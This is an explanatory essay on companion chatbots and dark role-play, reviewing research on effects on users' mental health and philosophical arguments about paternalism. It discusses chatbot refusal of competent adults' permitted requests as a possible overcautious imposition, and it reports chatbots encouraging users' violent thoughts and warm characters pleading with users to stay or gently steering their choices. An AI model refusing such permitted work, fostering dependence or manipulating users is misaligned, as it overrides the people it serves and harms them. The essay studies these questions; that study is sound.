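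After they began posting about Replika, users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did. They also wrote more about other people and about grief. The increase in grief suggests that bereavement could explain some of this. Someone whose husband dies may install Replika that month and also start writing about loss and loneliness, and matching on earlier posts can't account for a death that hadn't happened yet. The company behind Replika may also have caused some of the distress by removing erotic role-play in early 2023, at the start of the period Yuan and colleagues searched for users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research that found mourning and worse mental health among users after that change, even though they could still talk to their companions.

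### What happens when researchers assign the chatbot

Random assignment deals with the widow's case, because having just lost a husband doesn't affect which group someone is put in. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, but the main scale counted effects in either direction, so some of them may have meant an improvement.

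Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 compared with cold ones, but this effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

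The warm versions did make people more attached. Participants given one felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to have an AI companion in future, even though they found the chats less engaging over time. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is better evidence of escalation than anything in the content of Deng and colleagues' chats, but the escalation was in attachment.

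Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, 2024) reports that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and did so consistently in a longer test. That test lasted a week, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which also describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being. But in a two-week trial with 296 new students, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only students who texted another student became less lonely.

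Selection can affect some results even in a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of topic. People tend to remember the finding that those who spent longer with it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how long to spend, so this comparison has the same weakness as the survey of the imaginary town. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

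None of these trials tested role-play. Their participants discussed their day, their feelings or British politics with a friendly chatbot, mostly for five or ten minutes. The results suggest that a short daily chat of this kind probably does the average adult little harm or lasting good. An average near zero could also hide large effects in both directions. If half the users improved by a point and the other half got worse by a point, a trial would report no average change. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concluded that the same system intensifies whatever mood a user brings to it.

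### A trial that could answer the question

Researchers are unlikely to get ethical approval to assign depressed people to an abusive character for a year, but they might be allowed to ask people who already have one to take a break. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used this approach with 625 ChatGPT users, whom they randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time with others, and the drop in loneliness lasted for at least two weeks after they went back to AI. But most participants used ChatGPT for work and similar tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help instead, so the result may have little to do with companionship.

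For dark role-play, the trial would need three groups of existing players: one that carries on as usual, one that stops, and one that keeps using the app but switches to gentle characters. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether a change came from giving up cruelty or from giving up the chatbot. They would also have to follow everyone for months, because losing a companion can itself hurt for a while. If Ruth felt terrible two weeks after leaving Victor, he might have been good for her, or she might only miss him. Researchers would also need to record who was cruel to whom in the stories, because if they only counted violent messages, they would group Ruth with the man fighting alongside Sukuna.

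Even a good trial would probably be too small to detect an effect on the worst outcomes. Suppose that one player in 1,000 would have a suicidal crisis in a given month without dark role-play, and that dark role-play doubled the risk. Over that month, with 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect one crisis among those who had stopped and two among those who had carried on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need tens of thousands of participants to detect the effect, and only the companies have that many.

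## What do studies of dark fiction and of therapeutic role-play suggest?

Until somebody runs such a trial, the best guide is research on older activities that partly resemble dark role-play. Viewers watch fictional suicides, players shoot fictional enemies, some teenagers post abusive messages about themselves online, and some patients argue with an abusive character in an exercise arranged by a therapist. None of these activities involves software that improvises the other half of the scene.

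### A fictional suicide on television

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a seventeen-year-old girl who dies by suicide and leaves recordings blaming people she knew. Suicide-prevention groups objected that it showed the death explicitly and made seeking help look futile. They feared contagion, a rise in suicidal behaviour among people who learn of a suicide. Researchers also call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel whose suicide young readers were said to have imitated.

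*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) compared monthly suicide rates in the United States before and after the show's release. Among ten- to seventeen-year-olds, the rate in April 2017 was 28.9 per cent higher than expected from the trend and the season. The researchers estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. They found no significant change among adults. Homicides did not change either, which suggests that the rise in suicides was not part of a general rise in violence.

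Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, studied suicides among people aged ten to nineteen, using data going back to 1999. They found about 94 more suicides than expected in the three months after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, an increase of 13.3 per cent.

The two teams disagreed about who was affected. Bridge's team had expected the series to affect girls most, because its main character is a girl, but found a significant increase only in boys. Niederkrotenthaler's team found an increase of 12.4 per cent in boys and 21.7 per cent in girls.

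The communication researcher Daniel Romer doubted the result for boys. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he removed the long-term trend from the same data and found that the increase in boys' suicides in April was no larger than the one in March, when the series was available for only one day. Suicides among young men also rose by 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017, more than one television programme could plausibly explain.

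Bridge and colleagues, in *Formal Comment* (2020), answered that Netflix had advertised the series throughout March, that a boy in the story also attempts suicide, and that their models had accounted for trend and season. Romer, in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), doubted that a trailer could do as much harm as the series. He added that Niederkrotenthaler's team had found no association in girls. But that team's main model put the girls' increase at 27 per cent in April alone, and only a secondary check for April fell short of significance.

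Romer's point about March considerably weakens the case that the series affected boys. The increase in deaths among girls is more believable, since it followed the release and girls were the group most like the main character. But the increase was only 37 deaths, with a margin of error from about 12 to 62.

No one knows whether the young people who died had watched *13 Reasons Why*, as Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*. They found twelve usable studies. The two best studies of deaths, combined, gave a suicide rate 1.18 times the expected one, but both were about *13 Reasons Why*, and one was Niederkrotenthaler's own. Of four weaker studies, mostly of older programmes, only one found an increase. The review also found signs that studies showing no effect had gone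 unpublished.

### Which viewers, and which stories?

Surveys of viewers have found mixed results. Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series *13 Reasons Why* in *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*. Viewers who identified strongly with the main character tended to report more suicidal thoughts. In one survey, however, 59 per cent of viewers who had been suicidal before said they had fewer such thoughts after watching, and 16.5 per cent said they had more. That survey covered only people who had watched every episode, so it left out anyone who stopped watching because they found the story unbearable.

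In *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2*, Arendt, Scherr and colleagues surveyed 729 young adults shortly before the release of the second season of *13 Reasons Why* and again a month after it. Viewers who stopped partway through had a higher suicide risk than those who finished. Students who finished reported fewer suicidal thoughts and less self-harm than students who did not watch at all. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but viewers may still have stopped because they were already getting worse.

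This study is a reason for caution about the common advice that a user who dislikes a chatbot's story can just close the app. Closing the app ends the scene, but a user who leaves at the worst moment may go to bed thinking about the scene.

Some stories seem to protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, combined randomised trials in which people saw either an account of someone getting through a suicidal crisis or something unrelated. Six trials had follow-up data on suicidal thoughts from 569 vulnerable people. Those who saw the recovery story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

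Φ(0.22) ≈ 0.59,

so the average person who saw the story was doing better than about 59 per cent of those who did not. This is a small effect, and the trials followed people for four weeks at most. They did not show that the stories made people more willing to seek help.

Most of that evidence comes from true stories, but fiction may work too. In *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content*, Till, Strauss and colleagues showed each of 95 adults in Austria one of three films, which differed in how a crisis ended. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) cites this experiment as evidence that a fictional film about coping can protect viewers.

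Ruth has more reason to identify with Victor's wife than a viewer has to identify with a girl on a screen, because Ruth writes the wife's lines. Netflix cut the suicide scene in 2019, and everyone who streamed the series afterwards got the edited version. A chatbot company can't remove a scene for everyone in this way, because the model writes a new one for each user.

A hopeful ending is just as hard to guarantee. The recovery stories in the trials were complete before anyone saw them, whereas Ruth can write the wife's escape on Tuesday and have her back in the house on Wednesday. Unlike a television, though, a chatbot may be able to react when a user is in trouble, because it receives what the user writes.

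Researchers would also struggle to repeat these studies for chatbots, which spread gradually and had no single release date. The closest substitute is November 2025, when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. Researchers could check whether teenage suicide rates changed after that month, but Romer's objections about trend and season would apply again, and many of the barred teenagers may have moved to another app.

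### Violent video games

In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) found no link between violent games and aggression, despite the usual fear that players who practise violence will become violent. They interviewed 1,004 British teenagers aged fourteen and fifteen and the same number of their carers. The teenagers named the games they had played recently, and the researchers used official ratings to judge how violent these were. The carers reported how aggressively the teenagers had behaved in the past month. The researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance, so they could not search the data for whichever comparison gave a striking result.

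Studies that follow young people over time have similar results. According to *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a meta-analysis planned in advance, the long-term effect on youth aggression is close to zero, and weaker studies tend to find larger effects. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* disagrees, citing experiments, long-term studies and earlier meta-analyses that found more aggression among players. It argues that some studies will miss the effect because it is not large. The dispute is therefore about whether the effect is small or practically nil.

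That should reassure anyone worried about the man who role-played cutting up enemies alongside Sukuna. But these studies mainly examined whether players hurt other people, so they have little bearing on Ruth, whose character is the target of the violence. She might become sadder or more frightened without ever being aggressive to anyone.

*Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that players feel better after a violent game and mistake this for a release of aggression. A young woman interviewed by Deng and colleagues said that a harsh character calmed her down, but also that she was blunter with people afterwards. The same mistake would explain her account. Feeling better is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the anger has gone.

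An enemy in an ordinary shooting game follows rules its designers wrote in advance, and it can't respond if the player starts talking about a real person. A chatbot can respond, and some chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs encouraged users' violent thoughts about other people. Studies of conventional games could not have found anything similar.

### Posting abuse of oneself

Unlike a gamer, Ruth looks for someone who will insult her. The closest parallel may be digital self-harm, in which young people post abuse about themselves online, often anonymously, so that it appears to come from someone else. The American criminologists Justin Patchin and Sameer Hinduja drew attention to it by surveying school students, a minority of whom said they had done it. Some said they did it out of self-hatred, others as a joke or to see whether a friend would defend them. Students who had done it were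 much more likely to report suicidal thoughts and attempts.

In *"Digital self-harm" as a double-edged sword*, García Cerdán, Ligero Argudo and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in Salamanca, describe one patient, a fifteen-year-old girl who had been in hospital several times for self-harm and suicide risk. Because she was already so ill, it is hard to tell whether the online behaviour made her worse or was another symptom.

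The surveys have the same problem, but the posts could be a useful warning sign even if they don't cause suicidal thoughts.

In Deng and colleagues' study, the healthiest users had the most violent chats, so choosing a cruel character may not be the same kind of sign. How the user interacts with the character is probably a better one. Two fourteen-year-olds might both open Alice the Bully. One keeps typing comebacks until Alice loses the argument. The other deletes every reply in which Alice is kind and asks for another. Only the second resembles a teenager who posts abuse about herself, and a company could detect that pattern more easily from the chat than from Alice's description.

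A user's reasons can also change. *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* cites research showing that people use such material differently depending on how distressed they are. Some look for support in a crisis, and others record their recovery. Ruth might visit Victor for fun in February, but after her mother dies in March, she might visit him because she feels she deserves him.

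Some young people deliberately visit websites that encourage self-harm because they want privacy or fear being judged, according to *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*. Visitors to such sites are also less likely to seek professional help. A companion chatbot offers the same privacy. No other person sees what Ruth writes to it, so nobody can object, as a classmate might after seeing an abusive post in a case of digital self-harm. The chatbot can also generate new insults all night without Ruth having to think of each one, as a teenager who posts abuse about herself must.

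### An abusive character in therapy

Some therapists use abusive characters on purpose. *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018) reports that about a quarter of people with psychotic conditions continue to hear voices despite treatment. In AVATAR therapy, the patient talks to an avatar, a digital figure that represents the voice. The therapist speaks both as the avatar and as themselves.

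*Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices* describes sessions in which the avatar is hostile at first and the patient practises standing up to it. Later the avatar gives way, and the conversation turns to other matters, such as the patient's beliefs about the voice. The original course had six sessions.

Craig's team compared this with supportive counselling. After twelve weeks, people in the AVATAR group heard voices less often and found them less distressing, and they had improved more than the counselling group. Both groups had regular time with a sympathetic listener, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the trial took place at a single site, as Craig (2025) acknowledges in *AVATAR therapy*, and a result at twelve weeks cannot show that the benefit lasts.

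*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at several centres, designed for 345 people, that tested two versions of the therapy alongside usual treatment. The six-session version focused on assertiveness and self-esteem as well as facing the voice, so even the shorter version involved more than exposure to insults. The twelve-session version added work on how the patient's own history related to the voice.

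Imagery rescripting works on memories instead of voices. The patient imagines a distressing event and changes how it goes, for example by giving it a better ending. *Imagery Rescripting Versus Cognitive Restructuring for Social Anxiety* sets out three stages:

1. The patient relives the scene as their younger self, in the present tense.
2. They watch it as the adult they are now, and step in however they wish.
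3. They relive it as the younger self, this time with the adult's help, and ask for anything else they need.

The exercise took about 22 minutes on average and ended with the patient dwelling on the last, positive image. *Clinical Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Imagery Rescripting Only Compared to Imagery Rescripting* describes a treatment plan for post-traumatic stress disorder with twelve 75-minute sessions. The therapist spends the first explaining the technique and listing the patient's traumas. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found rescripting effective for distressing memories.

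These therapies show that a scene of abuse can be part of something that helps. They also support the idea behind some users' accounts of working through their own experiences in role-play. But the therapies surround the scene with arrangements that Ruth's app lacks:

| | AVATAR therapy | Imagery rescripting | Ruth's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Patients whom clinicians have assessed | Patients whom clinicians have assessed | Anyone who signs up, subject to age rules |
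| Who controls the abuser | The therapist | The patient, with a therapist's guidance | The model, Ruth and the stranger who wrote Victor |
| Who gains power | The patient, by plan | The patient, by plan | Whoever the script favours that night |
| When it ends | After six or twelve sessions | After an agreed number of sessions, each closing on a positive image | When Ruth stops |

The therapist's control of the abuser is probably the hardest of these for software to copy. If a patient's voice starts to shake, the therapist can soften the avatar or step out of the part and ask what is wrong. If Ruth's character grovels, Victor will most likely respond with more contempt. The model's safety training may sometimes soften him, but not because she has stood up to him.

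The patients also differ from Ruth in that they already have a persecutor, which the therapy tries to weaken. Ruth had none until she opened the app and met Victor. Someone like her may have nothing to treat, and the role-play could even leave her with a hostile voice she didn't have before.

A company could instruct the model to let Victor back down a little each time his wife stands up to him, and to end the story after a few weeks. None of these trials tested software that plays the abuser without a therapist, so we can't tell from them whether that would help anyone. Ruth also might not want these changes, because she chose a contemptuous husband and might be bored by a Victor who apologised in the sixth week.

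## When may a system that defers to its user refuse for the user's own good?

A company that made Victor apologise against Ruth's wishes would be overruling her for what it thought was her own good. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training language models to follow written principles, includes a principle against this. Under that principle, the model should explain any risk the user may have missed and then respect the user's choices about their own life, because the user has to live with the results. The principle excludes help with genuinely harmful conduct, so it doesn't settle what to do about a story that might harm only the person who asked for it.

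### Why Ruth's preference counts

Ruth would rather the chatbot spend the evening playing Victor as she wants than refuse. If nobody else minds either way, the evening with Victor is better by the Pareto principle.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) distinguishes two versions of the principle. The weak version ranks one option above another only if everybody prefers it, which can't help Ruth because her neighbours have no preference. The strong version requires only that at least one person prefers the option and nobody prefers the alternative. This version supports deference, and it doesn't require anyone to approve of Victor or understand what Ruth sees in him.

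But this argument fails if even one relative disapproves. Suppose Ruth's sister hears about Victor and wishes the app would refuse. Ruth and her sister now prefer different options, so the Pareto principle no longer ranks one option above the other. To protect Ruth's choice, we need a rule that her preference decides the matter even if other people object.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen gave such a rule a precise form. He wrote that society should leave you free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if a "nosey" majority wants you on your back. His condition, minimal liberalism, requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options for which their own preference decides society's ranking. Those pairs make up a person's protected sphere. If "Victor" and "no Victor" are a pair in Ruth's sphere, her sister's view doesn't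 affect how they are ranked.

### The Prude and the Lewd

Sen proved that a protected sphere can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example has two people, the Prude and the Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the Lewd enjoy it. The Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that the Prude had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
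|---|---|---|---|
| The Prude | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| The Lewd | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Call the outcomes P (the Prude reads it), L (the Lewd reads it) and N (nobody does). The ranking then takes three steps:

1. The choice between L and N is the Lewd's own business. The Lewd prefers L, so L is better than N.
2. The choice between N and P is the Prude's own business. The Prude prefers N, so N is better than P.
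3. Both of them prefer P to L, so by the Pareto principle P is better than L.

Writing ≻ for "is better than", we get

P ≻ L ≻ N ≻ P.

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome we choose, another ranks above it. Sen proved that no rule for combining people's preferences can satisfy both the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism for every possible set of preferences.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains it to produce what they like. Two raters and three possible outputs replace the two readers and the book. The same problem could affect Ruth, since a rater who will never talk to Victor may still have strong views on what he should be allowed to say to her.

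The paradox comes from what the Prude and the Lewd want for each other. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that it arises only when people have nosy preferences like these, so one reply is not to count them. Chang argues that a liberal account of welfare should exclude objectionable preferences, such as racist or malicious ones. He cites a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a large, prejudiced majority wants to remove a small minority. If every preference counts, the preferences of a big enough majority will outweigh those of the minority.

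Ruth's sister isn't malicious, but her preference is about how somebody else spends the evening. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) calls a change a liberal improvement if everyone in some group prefers it, at least one of them strictly, and it doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone outside the group. The sister's disapproval doesn't count under this definition, though a loss to her own welfare would.

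There are other ways to resolve the conflict. Chang keeps both principles by letting people trade their rights, so that the Prude could agree to read the book if the Lewd promises not to. Sen instead gave up the Pareto principle as a universal rule. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science website, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can survive even when we allow for people seeing the same act differently, as when Ruth sees a story and her sister sees abuse. Which solution we choose makes little difference to Ruth, because she has not traded away her right and all of them leave her free to play.

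Anyone who wants to limit a user's dark role-play has to claim that it affects other people, that her preference for it is not fully her own, or that something besides her preference matters. Harm to her family would support a limit without any appeal to her own good. The other two arguments have to work even if the role-play affects nobody else.

### Refusing and forbidding

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will do them good. A chatbot's refusal may not meet the first condition. A friend who found Victor distasteful could decline to play him without taking away any of Ruth's freedom.

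Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. Ruth has no obvious claim to the company's dialogue either. But she has written half the story, and if every app refused to continue it, the effect on her would be close to a ban. A company therefore still needs some justification for declining a scene, though probably less than a government needs for making the scene a crime.

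The company's reason also matters. Dworkin separates welfare paternalism, which protects a person's health or happiness, from moral paternalism, which protects their character. Some people would stop Ruth because they find it degrading for a woman to play a browbeaten wife, whether or not it makes her unhappy. A company that says it is protecting her mental health can't rely on that reaction and needs evidence about her mental health.

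### Is the choice her own?

*On Liberty* contains the standard example of a choice that doesn't reflect what the person wants. A man is about to cross a bridge, unaware that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, and others should only warn him.

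Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection. Ruth may well be absorbed an hour into a scene with Victor, but so is a reader who can't put down a thriller. Mill's exception would cover her only if she were unable to step back and think, and most of the time she can close the app.

He also accepts warning labels on poisons, since the buyer can't wish not to know that the drug is dangerous. An accurate label for Victor would be harder to write, because nobody has found out whether a year of evenings with him causes depression. The label could still warn that characters like him sometimes respond badly to people in crisis, which tests have shown.

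This is soft paternalism. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* also reads Mill as allowing interference only where the decision itself is defective. A soft paternalist may hold the man back while finding out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop him.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the soft view in most detail. A choice is less voluntary if the person acts under pressure, has a relevant fact wrong, reasons badly, hasn't thought carefully or is in an emotional state that hinders clear thinking. Few choices are free of all these defects, so in *Harm to Self* (1986) Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough, and requires more voluntariness as the possible harm becomes graver and harder to reverse.

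If v is how voluntary a choice is and t(h) is the level required for a harm h, the test is

respect the choice if v ≥ t(h).

Feinberg gives no numbers, but an invented scale from 0 to 10 shows how the test works. Suppose Ruth's choice to play scores 8 on a normal night, and risking a bad mood requires only 3, so she passes. After her mother's death she sleeps badly and can't concentrate, and her score falls to 6. She still passes if the worst likely result is a bad mood. But if she has begun to think about suicide, an insult from Victor could contribute to something irreversible. The required score might then rise to 9, and she would fail even if the story were no darker than before.

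The bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock object that a standard that rises with danger is inconsistent with Feinberg's claim that a person's right to decide comes before their good. If danger makes it easier to overrule someone, the reason for overruling them seems to be their own good. A defender of Feinberg could compare the test to a bank's security checks. The bank asks more questions before a large transfer than before a small one to make sure the instruction really comes from the customer, not to judge whether the customer is spending wisely.

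Feinberg also faces an objection from people who want even less interference. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that some people are impulsive and like being so. A driver who races along a foggy road on a whim may be acting entirely in character. Countries, too, may base their policies on delusions without losing their right to govern themselves. If Ruth opens the app on impulse every night and likes that about herself, the choice still seems to be hers.

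The chatbot may make the user's choice less voluntary. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a human-like system can press one option on a user by presenting it warmly and repeating it gently, until the user regards the decision as their own. After long use, people may also stop consulting anyone who would disagree. The paper concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. That goes too far, because if Ruth's agreement counted for nothing, the company could overrule her whenever it liked. Her agreement is weak evidence of autonomy when Victor has just begged her to stay, and much better evidence when she opens the app after a day at work. If Victor's pleading is the problem, the company can remove it and leave the rest of the story alone.

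### What she would want if she knew more

A voluntary choice can still rest on ignorance, so some philosophers and economists define a person's good by what that person would prefer if better informed. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind.

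The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want the actual you to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

The added step could matter for Ruth. A Ruth with perfect knowledge and a clear mind might find Victor dull and not want to talk to him. She might still want the actual Ruth, who is lonely on winter evenings, to keep the one thing she looks forward to. Before overruling her, a company would have to know whether talking to Victor harms her, as the milk would, or helps her, as the clear fluids would.

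These accounts make some interference look less arrogant. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes between judging people mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, including their ideal self's standard, and judging them by one wholly outside it. Suppose Ruth plays to sleep better, but the play keeps her awake. Someone who pointed this out would be helping her by a standard she already holds.

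Gerald Dworkin similarly distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes with the ends. (The Victorian Web uses "weak" for what Dworkin calls "soft" paternalism.) Keeping Ruth from Victor because he ruins her sleep would be weak paternalism, while keeping her from him because nobody should enjoy being belittled would be strong paternalism.

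But knowing what would be good for Ruth doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. Her doctor may know that she would be better off walking to work and still have no right to take her car keys. A company also can't consult the fully informed Ruth, so it has to guess her answer and could easily mistake its own tastes for hers. Often the actual Ruth could learn the missing facts, such as how she feels the next morning. Telling her those facts brings her closer to an informed preference without anyone having to guess it.

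### Ruth now and Ruth later

Suppose Ruth is well informed and enjoys Victor this year, but next year regrets the evenings she spent on him. Feinberg would respect her present choice. Arneson gives the example of young people who start smoking because it suits their image, even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist can't ban cigarettes to protect their older selves.

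Both the role-play and a limit on it can change what Ruth later approves of. After two years with Victor, she might think contempt is what marriage is like and be glad that nobody intervened. But she might also be glad of the limit if she had spent those years without him. If she would approve of either outcome, her gratitude can't justify the limit, because it doesn't show which outcome was better.

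What Ruth wants can also differ from what she enjoys. In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, some participants given a warm chatbot came to want it more while liking it less. If that happened to Ruth, she would open the app every night but enjoy it less and less. Under the Pareto principle, we would still rank each evening by what she chose, which is a good reason to doubt that choice alone measures how well her life is going.

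People who expect to want the wrong thing later can sometimes arrange in advance to be stopped. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter.

Ruth could similarly instruct the app on a calm Sunday not to play Victor after midnight for the next month, even if she asks. When it refuses her at half past midnight on Thursday, it overrules her current preference to follow her earlier one. This isn't clearly paternalism under Dworkin's definition, since she consented to it.

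But the system shouldn't always follow the earlier instruction. Ulysses has good reason to distrust what he will say while the Sirens are singing, but if Ruth calmly decides on Wednesday morning that midnight was too strict, she has simply changed her mind. Feinberg lets people commit their future selves quite far. Mill thinks nobody should enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, because liberty can't require that a person be free to give it up for good. A promise that Ruth can never cancel would have some of the same fault, but one that lapses after a month, or that she can cancel with a day's notice, would not.

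### The case for overruling a competent adult

A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to override even a calm, informed and competent choice for the person's own good. Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, defends this position in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people are bad at choosing means to their own ends, and that education doesn't fix this. They discount the future, overrate their own luck and stick with whatever they are used to. In her view, leaving them to fail shows no special respect for them, and taking a bad option away is sometimes kinder and more honest.

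Conly would restrict people's conduct to serve their own ends, not to replace those ends with better ones. She would allow a restriction only if the conduct works against the person's long-term aims, the restriction is effective, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would be more efficient. She thinks a ban on cigarettes would pass. In Dworkin's terms, her paternalism is weak because it interferes with means rather than ends, and hard because it applies even to competent adults.

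Arneson gives a different argument for hard paternalism, which is that how much a right protects varies from case to case. A seat-belt law and a law that dictates your religion both interfere with your choices, but the seat-belt law barely reduces your control over your life. Arneson thinks it fanatical to rule out a tiny interference that could prevent an enormous loss.

Arneson tests this with a rule that walkers must wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg could defend the rule as protection for people who haven't thought about the risk. So Arneson supposes that everyone has thought about it, that the careless walkers have bought insurance, and that the hunters feel no guilt when they shoot someone. He still finds the rule plainly sensible because of the harm to the walkers themselves.

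The example is persuasive, but its facts are much clearer than those in Ruth's case. Everybody knows what a bullet does and that red clothing helps. Before refusing Ruth the role-play with Victor, a company would have to show that it works against her long-term aims and that a refusal wouldn't just send her to another app with fewer safeguards. On present evidence it could show neither for a healthy adult. So a hard paternalist who takes Conly's tests seriously would leave the calm Ruth alone, at least until somebody runs a trial that settles the matter.

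### Error, disrespect and illness

In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) distinguishes two objections to paternalism. Permitting it may do more harm than good in the long run, and it may violate a right to autonomy even when it does good. Better evidence could answer the first objection in particular cases. That is why Dworkin, in his essay *Paternalism*, held that utilitarian arguments like Mill's create only a presumption against interference and can't rule it out altogether.

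Error is a serious problem for software because crises are rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs consistent with an acute mental-health crisis such as psychosis or mania, which comes to roughly 490,000 people. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of such users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users,

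people in crisis whom it flags = 700 × 0.90 = 630

people not in crisis whom it flags = 999,300 × 0.01 ≈ 9,993.

Only 630 of the 10,623 people it flags, about 6 per cent, are in crisis. That share could be higher on a companion app, where more users may be distressed, but dark stories would also set off more false alarms.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people it flags. There are about sixteen false alarms for each correct one, so an interruption does more good than harm only if it helps someone in crisis more than about sixteen times as much as it harms someone who isn't. Briefly asking Ruth how she is doing could easily meet that condition, but closing her account for a month might not, and it could cut her off just when she needed to talk.

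Most of the people who bear these burdens are not the ones the detector protects. Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it restricts more people than it is meant to help. The calm Ruth gains nothing from a filter designed for others, so the company has to admit that it is inconveniencing her to protect someone else, and can't justify her lost evening as being for her own good.

A refusal can also be insulting even when the risk is real. Kantian philosophers often hold that denying adults their own decisions treats them merely as a means to their own good. Feinberg says a reckless person's life "belongs to him and to no one else." Ruth, who keeps other people's accounts all day, may reasonably resent software that treats her as unable to handle a story.

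How the chatbot refuses makes some difference. *PsychoSafe* (2026) treats a refusal as a social interaction that affects a user's autonomy, emotions and sense of being understood, and reports that models can learn to refuse supportively. But a kind tone doesn't justify a refusal. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that people respond to heavy restrictions by leaving or finding a way round them, but adds that going along with everything a user asks abandons a duty of care.

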